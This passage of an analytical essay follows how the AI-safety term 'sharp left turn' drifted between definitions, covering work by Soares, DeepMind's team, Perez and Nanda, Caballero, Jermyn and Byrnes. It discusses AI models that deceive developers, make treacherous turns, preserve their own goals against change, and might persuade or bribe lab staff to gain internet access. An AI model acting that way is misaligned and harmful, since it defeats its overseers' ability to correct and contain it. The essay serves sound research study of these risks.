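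After that, the plan relies largely on the model to preserve its own goals. A system with goals usually has reason to keep them, since a later version with different goals would stop pursuing the current ones. The plan could therefore succeed even if alignment techniques failed during the turn, as the team had predicted. The team noted that human values seem to have survived the arrival of language and writing, but didn't rely heavily on this evidence, because evolution may have kept favoring people who cared about relationships and social status.

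The plan could fail early, since deceptive models may greatly outnumber aligned ones and the tools for reading a network's goals are still crude. It could also fail later if the model can't notice that its goals are changing. The team thought some ability to reflect on goals would probably come before general planning ability. Plenty of people who aren't good planners can foresee that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. But if all of a model's abilities generalize at the same time, it will be able to reflect on its goals only once the turn is under way, and the team says the plan doesn't work in that case.

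Simultaneity, one of the two claims marked optional in August, could make the plan fail, but the definition left it out. It included speed, which matters much less to the plan. Developers could follow nearly all of the plan's steps even if capabilities took ten years to rise. Only the rule about an approaching phase transition requires something like a jump.

In the comments, one reader objected that the plan misses the main way a sharp left turn goes wrong, in which an AI keeps its old goals and pursues them more and more capably, until it turns out that doing what humans wanted was never the best way to achieve them. Soares makes the same point with his analogy to evolution. Krakovna replied that she counted generalizing goals correctly as part of preserving them, and the team conceded in another reply that the plan sets the problem aside by assuming good goals at the start. The commenter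 was in effect restoring the original claim to a discussion that had defined the turn without it.

In the January interview, Krakovna went through the three claims again, and the first was now that "you get this rapid phase transition in capabilities". She contrasted this with gradual improvement, in which each system stays similar to the one before it. The contrast helps explain why the transition had come to seem so central, because techniques that worked on one system will probably still work on the next if the two are similar. She was worried about how different the new system would be, and a rapid change is one way to get a very different system, though a series of small changes can also produce one. She was speaking in conversation, so her exact words are limited evidence, but they agree with the definition from November.

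By the autumn, other writers were already connecting the phrase with emergent abilities, which are skills that appear abruptly as models get larger. The DeepMind team may have picked up some of that usage, so it was not necessarily the only source of the "sudden jump" meaning.

### How explainers retold it

AISafety.info is a website where volunteers and specialists answer common questions about AI risk. Its page *What is the "sharp left turn"?* has no date, but it describes the plan from the second part of the distillation, so this version must be later than that part.

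DeepMind's description begins with the original claim, almost in Soares's words, that an AI's capabilities generalize further than its alignment. The next sentence starts "In other words" and describes capabilities that "quickly generalize" while alignment can't "keep up". The two sentences don't mean quite the same thing, because the first compares how far capabilities and alignment generalize and the second compares how fast. Soares had already used "quickly" in the OpenMind story, in a sentence that closely resembles DeepMind's.

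The distillation's influence is clearer further down, where the explainer adopts its three claims. The phase transition is still only a possibility under the claim about capabilities, but under the claim about human intervention, it happens "too quickly for humans to notice or develop new alignment techniques in time". The DeepMind team had allowed that people might not be paying attention, or might notice the problem and still not solve it soon enough. AISafety.info attributes both failures to speed. It also says the scenario depends on all three claims, so it makes a fast transition necessary two paragraphs after presenting it as optional.

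The explainer's definition then changes without comment. At the end, an AI with good goals goes through a sharp left turn and is still aligned afterward. This is possible if the turn is a rise in capability, as in the second part of the distillation, but not under the explainer's original definition, in which capabilities have generalized further than alignment.

The Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference on AI risk, also keeps the generalization gap in its definition. Its research report on the topic describes AI systems undergoing "rapid capability generalization to novel domains while alignment properties fail to transfer". It credits Krakovna with refining the idea into three "testable" claims, the first being that capabilities generalize "discontinuously". In the August text, the first claim was that capabilities generalize far, and discontinuity was one of the options. The wiki's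 version is much closer to what Krakovna told Trazzi, so it has some basis, but a reader who trusts it will think the DeepMind breakdown requires a jump. The wiki also dates Soares's hypothesis to July 2022, the month of the sequel, but the original post appeared in June.

The table follows the definition through these texts. LessWrong's own topic page, which leaves speed out, stands apart from this chain.

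| Date | Text | Keeps | Adds | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Soares, closing summary | Starting point: capabilities generalize further than alignment | | |
| August 2022 | DeepMind distillation, part 1 | Far generalization; failure of alignment, now of techniques | Humans can't intervene; simultaneity and phase transition, both optional | |
| November 1, 2022 | *Threat Model Literature Review* | The generalization gap | Discontinuity, when weighing the evidence | |
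| November 25, 2022 | DeepMind distillation, part 2, opening sentence | A rise in capability | "Rapid" | Alignment; explicit breadth; "optional" |
| January 2023 | Krakovna interview | Failure of alignment techniques; humans can't intervene | "Rapid phase transition" as the first claim | Far generalization; "optional" |
| Undated, after November 2022 | AISafety.info | The generalization gap | "Quickly"; a transition too fast for humans | Other reasons humans might fail |
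| 2026 | The Longterm Wiki | The generalization gap | "Rapid"; "discontinuously" | "Optional" |

The two later explainers are closer to Soares than the second part of the distillation is, because both put alignment back into the definition. But both also keep speed, which had been added to the definition earlier.

### Was the distillation at fault?

The June post was too vague to be much use to a team deciding what to work on, so distilling it meant being more definite than its author had been. The team had to imagine a specific system and what would happen to it, and a sudden transition is a natural case to choose because it leaves developers the least time to react. The team also called the August text a work in progress and asked for corrections.

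The August breakdown was an improvement, and Krakovna still endorsed it when she later reviewed the post. It let people say exactly where they disagreed. Someone could accept that capabilities will generalize far but doubt that alignment techniques will fail, or accept both claims and expect humans to step in. The team also used it to find the weak point in its own plan, by asking what would happen if the simultaneity claim were true.

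That defence doesn't cover the opening sentence of the second part. The team could have stated a rapid transition as an assumption, much as they said that the whole discussion was conditional on a sharp left turn occurring, but they put it into the definition instead. I don't think this mattered much to them, since they knew what they had written in August, but it mattered to people who started with the later text. A reader of the August breakdown who expects smooth AI progress can reject the phase transition and still have three claims to worry about. If that reader knew only the November definition, they would conclude that smooth progress rules out a sharp left turn.

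## How was the term attached to jumps on benchmark curves?

In September 2022, two months before the DeepMind team put "rapid" into its definition, AI safety researchers Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda used "sharp left turn" for something you can see on a graph. They wrote on LessWrong that people were talking a lot about "abrupt generalization" in AI models, and named the sharp left turn as the most notable case. They didn't define it further before moving on to test scores.

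They came to the phrase through research on scaling, or how AI models change as developers make them larger and train them for longer. A language model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as its training uses more computing power, but its scores on particular tasks are much less orderly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of emergent abilities, where smaller models score no better than chance and scores then rise suddenly as models get larger. Nobody knew how to predict where the rise would come, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak notes in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023).

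Perez and Nanda worried that models might suddenly become able to deceive people or seek power in the same way. Developers would then get no warning shots and no chance to practice on milder versions of the problem. The staff of Soares's OpenMind also get no useful warning, but that is because their tests of good behavior don't reliably predict what happens later.

### Two curves for each task

Perez and Nanda took their evidence from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models. On seven of the tasks, accuracy stayed low as models grew and then turned sharply upward at a certain size. But the BIG-Bench researchers had also plotted the log-likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability the model gives it), and this rose smoothly on the same seven tasks.

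Suppose four models of increasing size assign the right answer probabilities of 0.1, 1, 10 and 60 percent, and the first three each assign a higher probability to some wrong answer. If every model gives its most probable answer, only the fourth is right. Accuracy stays at zero until the fourth model, although the probability of the right answer rose with each model, in equal steps on a logarithmic scale from the first to the third.

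Perez and Nanda inferred that people might be able to predict dangerous behavior before any model was capable of it. Researchers could measure the probability a model assigns to a deceptive or power-seeking response, and watch whether it rises as models get larger. They might even be able to test remedies before the behavior appeared in a model's output.

They later clarified that they thought researchers could predict whether a sharp left turn "towards deception/misalignment" would occur, but not exactly when. A rising curve would be a bad sign and might persuade other researchers to worry about building larger models, but it wouldn't show at what size to stop. It could also help alignment researchers decide which failures to work on.

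The clarification reintroduced misalignment but left out Soares's comparison between capabilities and alignment. Perez and Nanda considered one behavior at a time and asked whether it would appear abruptly. They also wrote about a model's capacity for deception, which isn't the same as an inclination to deceive. An aligned model that understood people well would probably be very capable of deceiving them.

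### Ten steps in a row

Scores can also jump because of how people grade the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the answer counts only if every step is right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of solving the problem is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power. When accuracy per step goes from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of solving the problem goes from about 0.11 to about 0.60.

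| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right | Natural logarithm of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| 0.65 | 0.013 | −4.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | −2.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.5 |

Accuracy on each step rises by the same amount from row to row. The chance of solving the whole problem barely changes at first, then rises by about 49 percentage points between the last two rows. The logarithm of that chance has no such jump, and its increases get slightly smaller.

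In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that much of what people called emergence was a "mirage" of this kind. For example, models seem to learn to add two four-digit numbers abruptly when only exact answers count, but their improvement is more gradual and easier to predict when they get partial credit for being close, measured by how many characters would have to change.

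Barak compares this to an athlete training to jump a one-meter hurdle. The height she can jump increases steadily, but her chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain within a short time. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, so he doesn't conclude that emergence is only a mirage. One wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can ruin everything after it, and a program that won't run gets no partial credit. People also may not know how to divide a difficult task into steps until some model has solved it. He writes that even if you could predict a larger model's average error exactly, you might not be able to say which new tasks it would solve.

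A score can jump because of how the test is graded and still matter a great deal. For example, if an attack on a computer network takes ten steps, the defenders care about the chance that all ten succeed.

### What the replies disputed

A skeptical commenter on Perez and Nanda's post asked where on each smooth line they would have predicted the jump, and what in the graphs they would have based the prediction on. The commenter also noticed that the post showed smooth curves only for tasks on which accuracy jumped. If the likelihood of the right answer rose just as smoothly on the tasks where accuracy stayed flat, a smooth rise wouldn't distinguish a skill that was about to emerge from one that wasn't.

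Another commenter thought the smooth curves were good evidence that the models themselves were changing gradually. They also thought you could estimate where a jump would occur from how the test defines success, how long the answers are, and how much the model's output varies. To check this, the commenter proposed showing someone detailed results from the smaller models and asking them to predict the large models' scores without seeing them. The commenter expected this to work, but agreed that Perez and Nanda hadn't done it.

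They also disagreed about what happens inside a network. The skeptic cited the "induction bump" that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had found. During training, a language model fairly abruptly develops a mechanism for continuing patterns from earlier in a text, but its overall error curve shows only a small bump, so a smooth curve can hide a sudden internal change. The other commenter replied that accuracy and likelihood seem to improve together on the predictions this mechanism helps with. On the BIG-Bench tasks, the two measures came from the same questions and only one of them jumped, so the induction bump probably didn't explain the jump.

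I think the reply is right about those seven tasks, but that doesn't show likelihood is a reliable warning in general. Barak describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained networks to learn parities, which means determining whether a count is odd or even. The networks' error and their loss, the quantity that training reduces, both dropped abruptly. Only the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, showed gradual progress. The usual curves would have given no warning, and seeing the progress would have required knowing which weights to look at.

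Deception raises a further problem because there is no answer key. One reader asked what curve could predict a model's ability to hack the firmware of a computer chip. For some behaviors, researchers can ask a model questions and measure the probability it gives the worrying reply, but the result depends heavily on how they ask. A flat curve may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt yet. In another experiment from 2022, researchers tested Google's PaLM models on a BIG-Bench task called Web of Lies. With the standard prompt, models of every size scored 50 percent, which is chance. When researchers prompted them to reason step by step, accuracy rose with size from about 45 percent to about 100 percent.

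A rising curve can also be misread. A commenter pointed to a graph from Wei and colleagues in which the probabilities of both the right and the wrong answers rose slowly as models grew, and diverged only after about 10²² computing operations. Similarly, a deceptive reply may become more probable because the model is getting better at writing coherent replies of every kind. To tell whether the model is becoming more deceptive, you would have to compare the probability of the deceptive reply with that of an equally coherent honest one.

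Perez and Nanda's critics had a good case against using likelihood to determine when jumps happen. The clarification left a more modest proposal, which was to look at whether a bad behavior becomes more or less probable as models grow. That seems useful even if nobody can say when the behavior will cross a threshold.

### Were they talking about the same thing?

The post's title said that people might be able to see sharp left turns coming, but several readers were unsure whether the post was about Soares's idea. One liked the research but called the title clickbait and doubted that Perez and Nanda meant the same concept as Soares. Another felt "deceived by the title" and was fairly sure that rapid generalization of capabilities was different from a sharp left turn.

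A third reader, confused for the opposite reason, assumed that "the sharp left turn is a sudden change in capabilities" and asked how a method that couldn't predict when the change would come was relevant. So by the autumn of 2022, people commenting on the same post were already correcting one another using incompatible definitions.

The objection closest to Soares's own argument used chimpanzees as an example. Someone who measured how likely a chimpanzee is to invent algebra, to see whether a sharp left turn was near, would get an answer of practically zero, even though humans, a closely related species, did invent it. But Perez and Nanda's method assumes that a future ability leaves some trace in today's models. Soares would expect the same difficulty in measuring good behavior, such as willingness to accept shutdown, in systems that can't yet reason well about why they might resist.

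### Caballero's formula for a bend in the curve

Ethan Caballero, then a doctoral student at the Mila AI institute in Montreal, gave the jump meaning a more mathematical form. According to an answer to Chris Leong's LessWrong question about the term, Caballero took a sharp left turn to be a transition from a slower scaling regime to a faster one. The idea comes from his work on a formula for such transitions, which *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) fits to results from many kinds of AI system.

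They start from an ordinary power law, *y* = *a* + *b*·*x*^(−*c*₀). Here *x* is whatever developers are increasing, such as the amount of training data, and *y* is a measure of performance, such as the error rate. If you subtract *a* and put both axes on a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line. Real results often bend, so the formula has an extra factor for each bend, or "break":

*y* = *a* + *b*·*x*^(−*c*₀) · ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ [1 + (*x*/*d*ᵢ)^(1/*f*ᵢ)]^(−*c*ᵢ·*f*ᵢ)

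The symbol ∏ means that the factors for all the breaks are multiplied together.

| Constant | What it sets |
|---|---|
| *n* | The number of breaks, which join *n* + 1 nearly straight segments |
| *a* | The limit that *y* approaches however large *x* becomes |
| *b* | The height of the curve on the graph |
| *c*₀ | The slope of the first segment, which is zero if small systems are only guessing |
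| *c*ᵢ | The change in slope at break *i* |
| *d*ᵢ | The value of *x* at which break *i* comes |
| *f*ᵢ | How sharp break *i* is, with smaller values for sharper breaks |

If *y* is an error rate, a positive *c*ᵢ means the error falls faster after the break, which would be a sharp left turn in Caballero's sense. A negative *c*ᵢ means slower progress, or even a period in which larger systems do worse.

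The sharpness constant, *f*₁, determines how much warning there is before a break. Suppose a system's error rate starts at 1 and has a single break at 1,000 training examples, after which the error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples (*a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c*₀ = 0, *c*₁ = 1, *d*₁ = 1,000). If *f*₁ is 1, the break is gradual, and the error is already down to 0.67 at 500 examples. If *f*₁ is 0.1, the error at 500 examples is still 0.9999. By 10,000 examples, the two errors are almost equal again, at 0.09 and 0.10. The early sign of the break in the second case is a drop of one part in ten thousand, which random variation between training runs would hide.

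Caballero and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained very small networks to add four-digit numbers. They used datasets of 144 to 1,008 examples and averaged more than a thousand runs at each size. The break came at about 415 examples, but they needed results from datasets of at least 720 to extrapolate the rest of the curve accurately. When they simulated the curve without random variation, as if they had infinitely many runs, they still needed results up to about 415. They could not predict a break this sharp from the results before it, only how the improvement would continue once it had started.

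They acknowledge that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break if it lies far enough beyond the available data. Compared with four earlier formulas, theirs extrapolated best on 69 percent of the image tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks. With enough breaks, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, but they usually needed only a few.

The write-up of an interview, *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), has a section on predicting sharp left turns. According to that section, the more gradual a break is (the larger its *f*ᵢ), the easier it could be to predict. If every future break is very gradual, it may even be possible to predict several, though this can require a very large number of training runs. According to a footnote, that requirement made the method purely theoretical for large language models at the time. In the paper itself,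 Caballero and colleagues call the bends "breaks" or "inflection points" and don't use the phrase "sharp left turn".

Caballero's usage defines the jump more precisely than Soares's metaphor did, but it also makes sharp left turns very common. Caballero and colleagues call any curve with at least one break emergent, which describes nearly every curve in their paper. If every change from slower to faster improvement is a sharp left turn, then a tiny network that can do nothing except add takes one when it learns to add.

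### None of these curves measures alignment

BIG-Bench accuracy, the likelihood of a right answer, and error on four-digit addition all measure capability. They can't show whether a system's good behavior extends as far as its skills do, so they can't confirm or refute Soares's original claim.

Two curves in the appendix to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* come a little closer. One, labeled "AI alignment", shows how highly crowdworkers rated replies from language models trained to be helpful. The other shows error on a test of whether models are helpful, honest and harmless. Both compare models of different sizes on a fixed kind of test. Soares expected scores like these to improve before the turn, so smooth improvement is compatible with his forecast. Testing the forecast would require putting systems in situations far outside their training and measuring both how competent they were and whether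 they still did what their developers intended.

The appendix also shows how well a robot handled objects in colors that weren't in its training data. This is at least a small case of capability generalizing, but there was no separate measure of the robot's alignment to compare it with.

### Predicting emergence since 2022

The 2022 results come from models that are now several generations old, and researchers have since made some progress on the problem that Perez and Nanda raised. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that still performed at chance on a task could be used to predict when larger models would do better than chance.

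Snell and colleagues gave weaker models extra training, called finetuning, on the task itself. These models then began to do better than chance, and training on more examples moved the point of emergence earlier. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extended it to the case where a model sees only a few examples in its prompt, the usual test for emergence. They tried this on grade-school math problems, questions about everyday knowledge, judgments of whether sentences are grammatical, and MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. In some cases they could correctly predict emergence in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

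Their work also weakened the claim that emergence is always an artifact of grading. On MMLU and the everyday-knowledge questions, performance still turned upward abruptly when they used a continuous measure based on probabilities. This doesn't prove that the models changed abruptly inside, because some other measure might be smooth. But anyone relying on that measure for advance warning, as Perez and Nanda had hoped to, wouldn't have got any.

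Four times the computing power isn't very far ahead compared with the jump from OpenAI's first GPT to GPT-2. Barak notes that GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters and about ten times the data, which implies roughly a hundredfold increase in computing power. Snell and colleagues also tested tasks that larger models could already do, so they knew where emergence had occurred and had examples to train on. For a skill that no model has shown yet, developers may not have such examples, or may not know that the skill is worth testing for.

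In 2025, other researchers did something closer to what Perez and Nanda had proposed. They compared how the likelihood of text about scheming, self-replication and resistance to correction changed as they trained models with more computing power. The differences between these behaviors widened as computing power increased, while the models' performance in different fields of knowledge became more alike. Training each model took between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, at most a hundredth of the 10²² at which right and wrong answers had separated in Wei and colleagues' graph.

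## What attempts were made to fix the meaning, and did they hold?

Less than four weeks after Perez and Nanda's post, the alignment researcher Adam Jermyn began a LessWrong post on the sharp left turn by defining it as a point where capabilities generalize beyond alignment. In his description, the AI becomes much more capable than aligned, so it starts to exploit the flaws in its alignment. Jermyn restored the comparison between capabilities and alignment that Perez and Nanda had left out, and he didn't mention speed.

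### A turn at any level of ability

Jermyn gave two examples of such flaws. Developers might train an AI toward a goal that is close to what they want but not identical, and an AI that pursues it hard enough will produce results they don't want. Or the AI might have learned a stand-in for their goal, and they don't notice until it is capable enough to achieve the stand-in without achieving the goal.

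He compared three scenarios for how capable AI would be when the first turn happened. In the weak scenario, models take the turn before they can do much harm, so researchers can watch models that looked aligned go wrong as they get larger, study why some become deceptive, and try again. In the strong scenario, models become superhuman researchers while still aligned, and they can help solve the problem before the turn comes.

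Jermyn thought the human-level scenario was the most dangerous because researchers would have no harmless failures to learn from and no superhuman help. One commenter was more hopeful and proposed studying human-level AIs inside simulations that the AIs didn't know were simulations. Jermyn replied that developers would probably train such systems on huge amounts of human writing. The systems would then know about computers and people, and one might persuade or bribe somebody in the lab to give it internet access.

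The outcome depends on the order in which models take the turn, become dangerous, and become capable of superhuman research as their abilities grow. For example, a model might be able to make a known pathogen from instructions on the internet, and distribute it competently, without being able to do new science. If it took the turn at that stage, it could be deadly before any model was much help with alignment. Jermyn hoped researchers could influence the order, for instance by putting weak models in situations that encourage alignment to fail.

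His definition works well for gradual change. In case B above, capabilities pass alignment after six months without any jump. The turn happens at that point under his first sentence and somewhat later under his second, when the system is "much" more capable than aligned.

But Soares could hardly have accepted the weak scenario, because he used the phrase for abilities broad enough to reshape the world, and a model with those abilities isn't harmless. Jermyn had clarified that a sharp left turn doesn't require a jump, but had also made it harder to tell how capable a system must be to undergo one.

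### Leong's five candidates

On December 9, 2022, Chris Leong asked LessWrong's readers how to define the term. He had read Soares's post and found its definition not completely crisp, which bothered him because the phrase was now in wide use. He listed five things it might include:

1. Capabilities generalize further than values.
2. This happens, or starts to matter, when the AI reaches a certain level of power.
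3. Capabilities increase very fast.
4. The AI then makes a treacherous turn, meaning that it has only seemed aligned and now acts against its developers.
5. The change from apparent good behavior to treachery is also very fast.

Leong thought the post seemed to define the term by the first item, and that the others were connotations. He wanted to know which of them belonged in the definition.

People who agree on the first item can still accept or reject the second and third independently. The fifth makes sense only with the fourth, so they can accept neither, the fourth alone, or both. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible definitions. Soares's closing summary requires only the first item, while the OpenMind story arguably contains all five, so two careful readers of the same post could come away with different definitions.

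Leong's question drew four comments, according to LessWrong's topic page on the sharp left turn. One answer described Caballero's usage, which resembles the third item on Leong's list without the first. The answer therefore gave him the meaning of a sudden jump in capability, but didn't help him choose from his list.

### Two reviews and a topic page

LessWrong users review older posts each year, and two of these reviews tried to clarify the term. In one, Krakovna reviewed the first part of her own team's distillation. She still endorsed its breakdown into claims, but wished the team had related them to a broader account of AI risk, which she called the "consensus" threat model. She now considered the sharp left turn a special case of that model.

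As a special case of the broader model, the sharp left turn includes its claims that capabilities generalize far and humans fail to intervene, and adds others. The broader model doesn't require capabilities in different fields to generalize together or discontinuously. It also doesn't require alignment techniques to fail because they are fundamentally inadequate for more powerful systems, though Krakovna thought it probably needs a weaker version of that claim. For instance, an AI can deceive its developers only if their tools for reading its reasoning miss the deception.

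People who expect smooth progress could therefore keep most of the threat model, but Krakovna gave them little reason to keep calling it a sharp left turn. She listed discontinuity among the claims that the broader model leaves out, which makes it seem part of what distinguishes the sharp left turn, even though it was optional in the breakdown she had just endorsed.

A LessWrong reviewer of Soares's post had often been surprised in 2023 by people in the field who had read it but missed its explanation of why alignment breaks. On this account, the term refers to a particular process that makes capabilities generalize further than alignment, so observing that gap isn't enough to identify a sharp left turn.

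The reviewer imagined training a neural network by rewarding success. At first the network is a loose collection of habits that together roughly serve some goals. Training favors whatever makes the network more effective, and a single coherent agent is more effective than a loose collection of habits, so training pushes the network toward becoming one. But the agent would store its goals differently, and agents with many different goals would score equally well, so training doesn't push it toward keeping the old goals.

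The reviewer, who admitted not understanding the problem well, thought this could happen gradually, as the more capable parts of the network came to dominate the rest, or abruptly, with the network switching to a coherent solution as in grokking. The explanation of why goals get lost is the same in both cases, so it doesn't require the change to be sudden.

The version of LessWrong's topic page last edited on December 30, 2024 defines a sharp left turn as a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalize across many domains, but the alignment properties that held earlier don't generalize to those domains. This definition is stricter about alignment than Krakovna's and less strict about mechanism than the other reviewer's. It doesn't mention speed.

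They do say that this happens "as an AI trains", which fits badly with Soares's reply to Hebbar that much of an AI's ability would come from sources other than training. The page also lists 24 posts, and its editors include some that use the term differently, such as Perez and Nanda's post about jumps on benchmark curves, which is third in the list.

### Byrnes's account of autonomous learning

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, made the most thorough attempt in January 2025. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he tried to explain why people disagreed so much about the turn, starting with how humans discover things.

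Mathematicians shut in a building for a month with only pens and paper will learn more mathematics without any new data. Byrnes calls this autonomous learning and says it takes three abilities: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that each new idea can build on the last. Evolution does something similar with variation, natural selection and inheritance.

An AI can easily select good ideas when something else can check them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself in a simulator that could always determine who had won. Programs such as Lean can check a formal proof with the same certainty. But no program can check a military strategy or a plan for making AGI safe. For these, humans have to rely partly on experiments and partly on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know.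 Humans built modern mathematics this way, long before they had software to check it. By this standard, an AI that finds proofs with Lean's help hasn't yet shown that it can learn autonomously in other fields.

Byrnes agreed that the chatbots of the time had some discernment. OpenAI's o1 model, for example, would stop partway through its reasoning because it had noticed a mistake. But he thought publicly available models largely lacked the third ability. A person who realizes that a belief is wrong can drop it permanently, and the next textbook can leave it out. A model could keep such a correction only within its context window, the limited text it can work with at one time, unless its developers trained it again. Byrnes didn't rule out that models would have all three abilities within a year, or that OpenAI's unreleased models were already developing them.

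An AI with all three would keep discovering things, and each discovery would give it new options, so it would in effect move itself outside its training distribution. Yudkowsky's argument about reality hitting back would then apply, and Byrnes adds to it by explaining where the unfamiliar situations come from.

Byrnes invented a demigod called Ev to show how strange the results could be. Ev designed humans 100,000 years ago to be good at passing on their genes, tested them in Africa, and then left them alone. She has designed many other species, and when one surprises her, the cause is usually external, such as a colder climate. Occasionally a species changes its own surroundings, for example by digging holes that alter the soil. But nothing has surprised her as much as humans, who now take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and explore imaginary landscapes without leaving the house.

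Byrnes is confident that Ev would be even more shocked if she came back after another 100,000 years. On this view, the turn continues past the initial jump from having no science to having some, because humans have kept creating new situations for themselves ever since they could learn autonomously.

Byrnes left open how fast the AI version would happen. Developers might start a training run with a better algorithm and watch the system's abilities rise without leveling off. He would bet on a more gradual transition, perhaps over a couple of years, though he expects people to waste that time.

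### The exchange with Joel Burget

In the comments, Joel Burget gave two reasons for optimism. The first was that developers tell AI systems far more about what they want than Ev told humans. Language models learn from millions of personal stories, court decisions and works of philosophy, while Ev gave humans only some crude drives.

Burget's second reason was that capabilities would probably rise gradually. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing power needed to train a model grows as the 20th power of the accuracy you want. By that rule, a 10 percent gain in accuracy takes nearly seven times as much computing power, and doubling the accuracy takes about a million times as much. Developers could then learn from each model and correct its faults before building a much stronger one. Burget warned that large improvements in algorithms could speed up progress, and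 that recursive self-improvement might defeat his argument entirely.

Byrnes paraphrased this, in what he called an uncharitable way, as the claim that there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet. Burget replied that he had only addressed how fast a turn would happen, not whether it would. The phrase made him think of something sudden, so evidence that capabilities rise slowly seemed relevant. Like Krakovna, he thought alignment techniques would probably carry over from one model to a similar one.

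Byrnes tried again by comparing humans with language models. People have basically the same brains as they did 100,000 years ago, but they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them bigger brains or better training data. Language models improve because humans keep giving them those things.

Byrnes guessed that Burget would take this to mean recursive self-improvement, and explained that it didn't. He compared an AI that builds better AIs to an early human who breeds more intelligent descendants. Early humans never did that, but learned more with the brains they had. Byrnes then gave his clearest definition of the sharp left turn, the transition from AI that can't do open-ended autonomous learning to AI that can. He added that it "doesn't have to happen overnight".

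Burget thanked him but still didn't think he had missed the point. He also found autonomous learning scary and agreed with what Byrnes had written about speed. He had been responding mainly to arguments about scaling that he had seen elsewhere.

By the end, Burget and Byrnes agreed on almost everything except what we can learn from current progress. Burget would be surprised if progress was continuous and a turn still came without warning. Byrnes expected autonomous learning to come from a change in how developers build or train AI, in which case smooth results from the old methods would be little guide to the new one. Burget's argument is still good if the change is gradual, because developers could then study systems partway through it.

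### Restoration or replacement?

Byrnes restored much of Soares's meaning. He treated speed as a question about the turn, not part of its definition, and focused on abilities that work in any field. He also expanded on Soares's brief remarks about an AI that gains ability through its own thinking.

However, the definition Byrnes gave Burget doesn't mention alignment, so an AI that started learning autonomously and remained aligned would still have taken a sharp left turn. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic that an AI would remain aligned, but he doesn't consider it impossible. When he discusses whether an AI would remain obedient after its own reflection, he calls the step "neither fine-by-default nor doomed".

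The two definitions can also classify real systems differently. Suppose an AI comes out of training able to do kinds of science that nobody trained it on, and behaves badly when it does them, but never learns anything more. That fits the original claim, but it isn't a turn in Byrnes's sense. In case A above, a new training method adds 50 domains in a month. Whether that counts as a turn for Byrnes depends on whether the method taught the AI to work things out for itself or only gave it more skills. He had turned Soares's explanation of why goals get left behind into a definition, which gave the term another meaning.

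Byrnes wasn't completely consistent either. He told another commenter that constant correction could eliminate "sharp-left-turn-type problems", provided the AIs always thought like their human supervisors and had the same powers. He added that this was how he defined and understood such problems "right now". Here the phrase refers to the failure of alignment as well as the new ability.

Byrnes's review had a better chance than any earlier one of fixing the term's meaning. LessWrong featured it and praised it in a note as an advance in the canonical "state of the argument". But people went on using the term in other ways. In September 2025, *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* interpreted the term using the idea of "slack", and described the human sharp left turn as the moment when culture let learning build up across generations. A commenter on Byrnes's review had already used "slack" to mean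 how much freedom an optimizing process has between corrections, and Byrnes had replied that he didn't understand the comment. In 2026, the Longterm Wiki's report still described the turn as rapid.

### What Soares and his colleagues added

Soares's last known explanation of the term is in the July 2022 sequel. The restatement at its start leaves out speed, but a later passage includes it. There, Soares criticizes the plan to elicit an AI's latent knowledge for assuming that systems don't "take sharp left turns and rapidly become highly capable" in many new domains. This sentence mentions both breadth and speed, so it doesn't settle which one defines the term.

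In a discussion on LessWrong, a critic suggested that MIRI's researchers expected a sharp left turn because they believed AI would at some point start to work very well far outside its training. Bensinger agreed, and thought this belief was ordinary. He argued that teaching someone to find their way around in general is easier than teaching them to do it everywhere except in parking garages. Similarly, he thought an AI that becomes an excellent physicist will probably be able to learn chemistry.

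The critic suspected that MIRI's researchers started from a taste for discontinuity and then found arguments to support it. Bensinger replied that it was the other way around. He expected discontinuity because general intelligence is powerful and because AGI is an invention, and inventions go from not working to working at a particular time. He was inferring a jump from his view of generality, and someone could share that view but doubt the inference.

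Soares, Bensinger and Yudkowsky do not appear to have given a later definition, though there could be one in a comment thread. Readers had asked for clarification. In his reply to the July sequel, Cotton-Barratt said he wanted to understand what exactly would count as a sharp left turn, and whether there would be one. A commenter on the June post listed four possible reasons to expect a turn, including sudden jumps in capability and learning that happens between training steps, then asked whether someone who knew that progress would be slow and continuous should still worry.

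A yes or no from Soares would have cleared up much of the confusion about speed, but he didn't give one. One reader did reply, saying only that learning between training steps had become easier to imagine.

### Why no definition settled the matter

The meaning did not stay fixed, partly because Soares gave no formal definition, so people who wanted to correct someone else's usage had nothing precise to quote. Those who tried to define the term were also working on different problems, which shaped their definitions. Jermyn wanted to know when the turn would come, so he defined it as a threshold. Krakovna was comparing threat models, and Byrnes was writing about how minds learn.

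| Definition | Place of alignment | Place of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Jermyn, September 2022 | Capabilities must generalize beyond it | Not mentioned |
| Krakovna's review | Alignment techniques must prove inadequate | Discontinuity listed among the claims, though optional in the breakdown |
| Review of Soares's post | Must fail through a particular process | Gradual or abrupt |
| LessWrong's topic page, December 2024 | Must fail to generalize | Not mentioned |
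| Byrnes, January 2025 | Likely to fail afterward | Overnight or over years |

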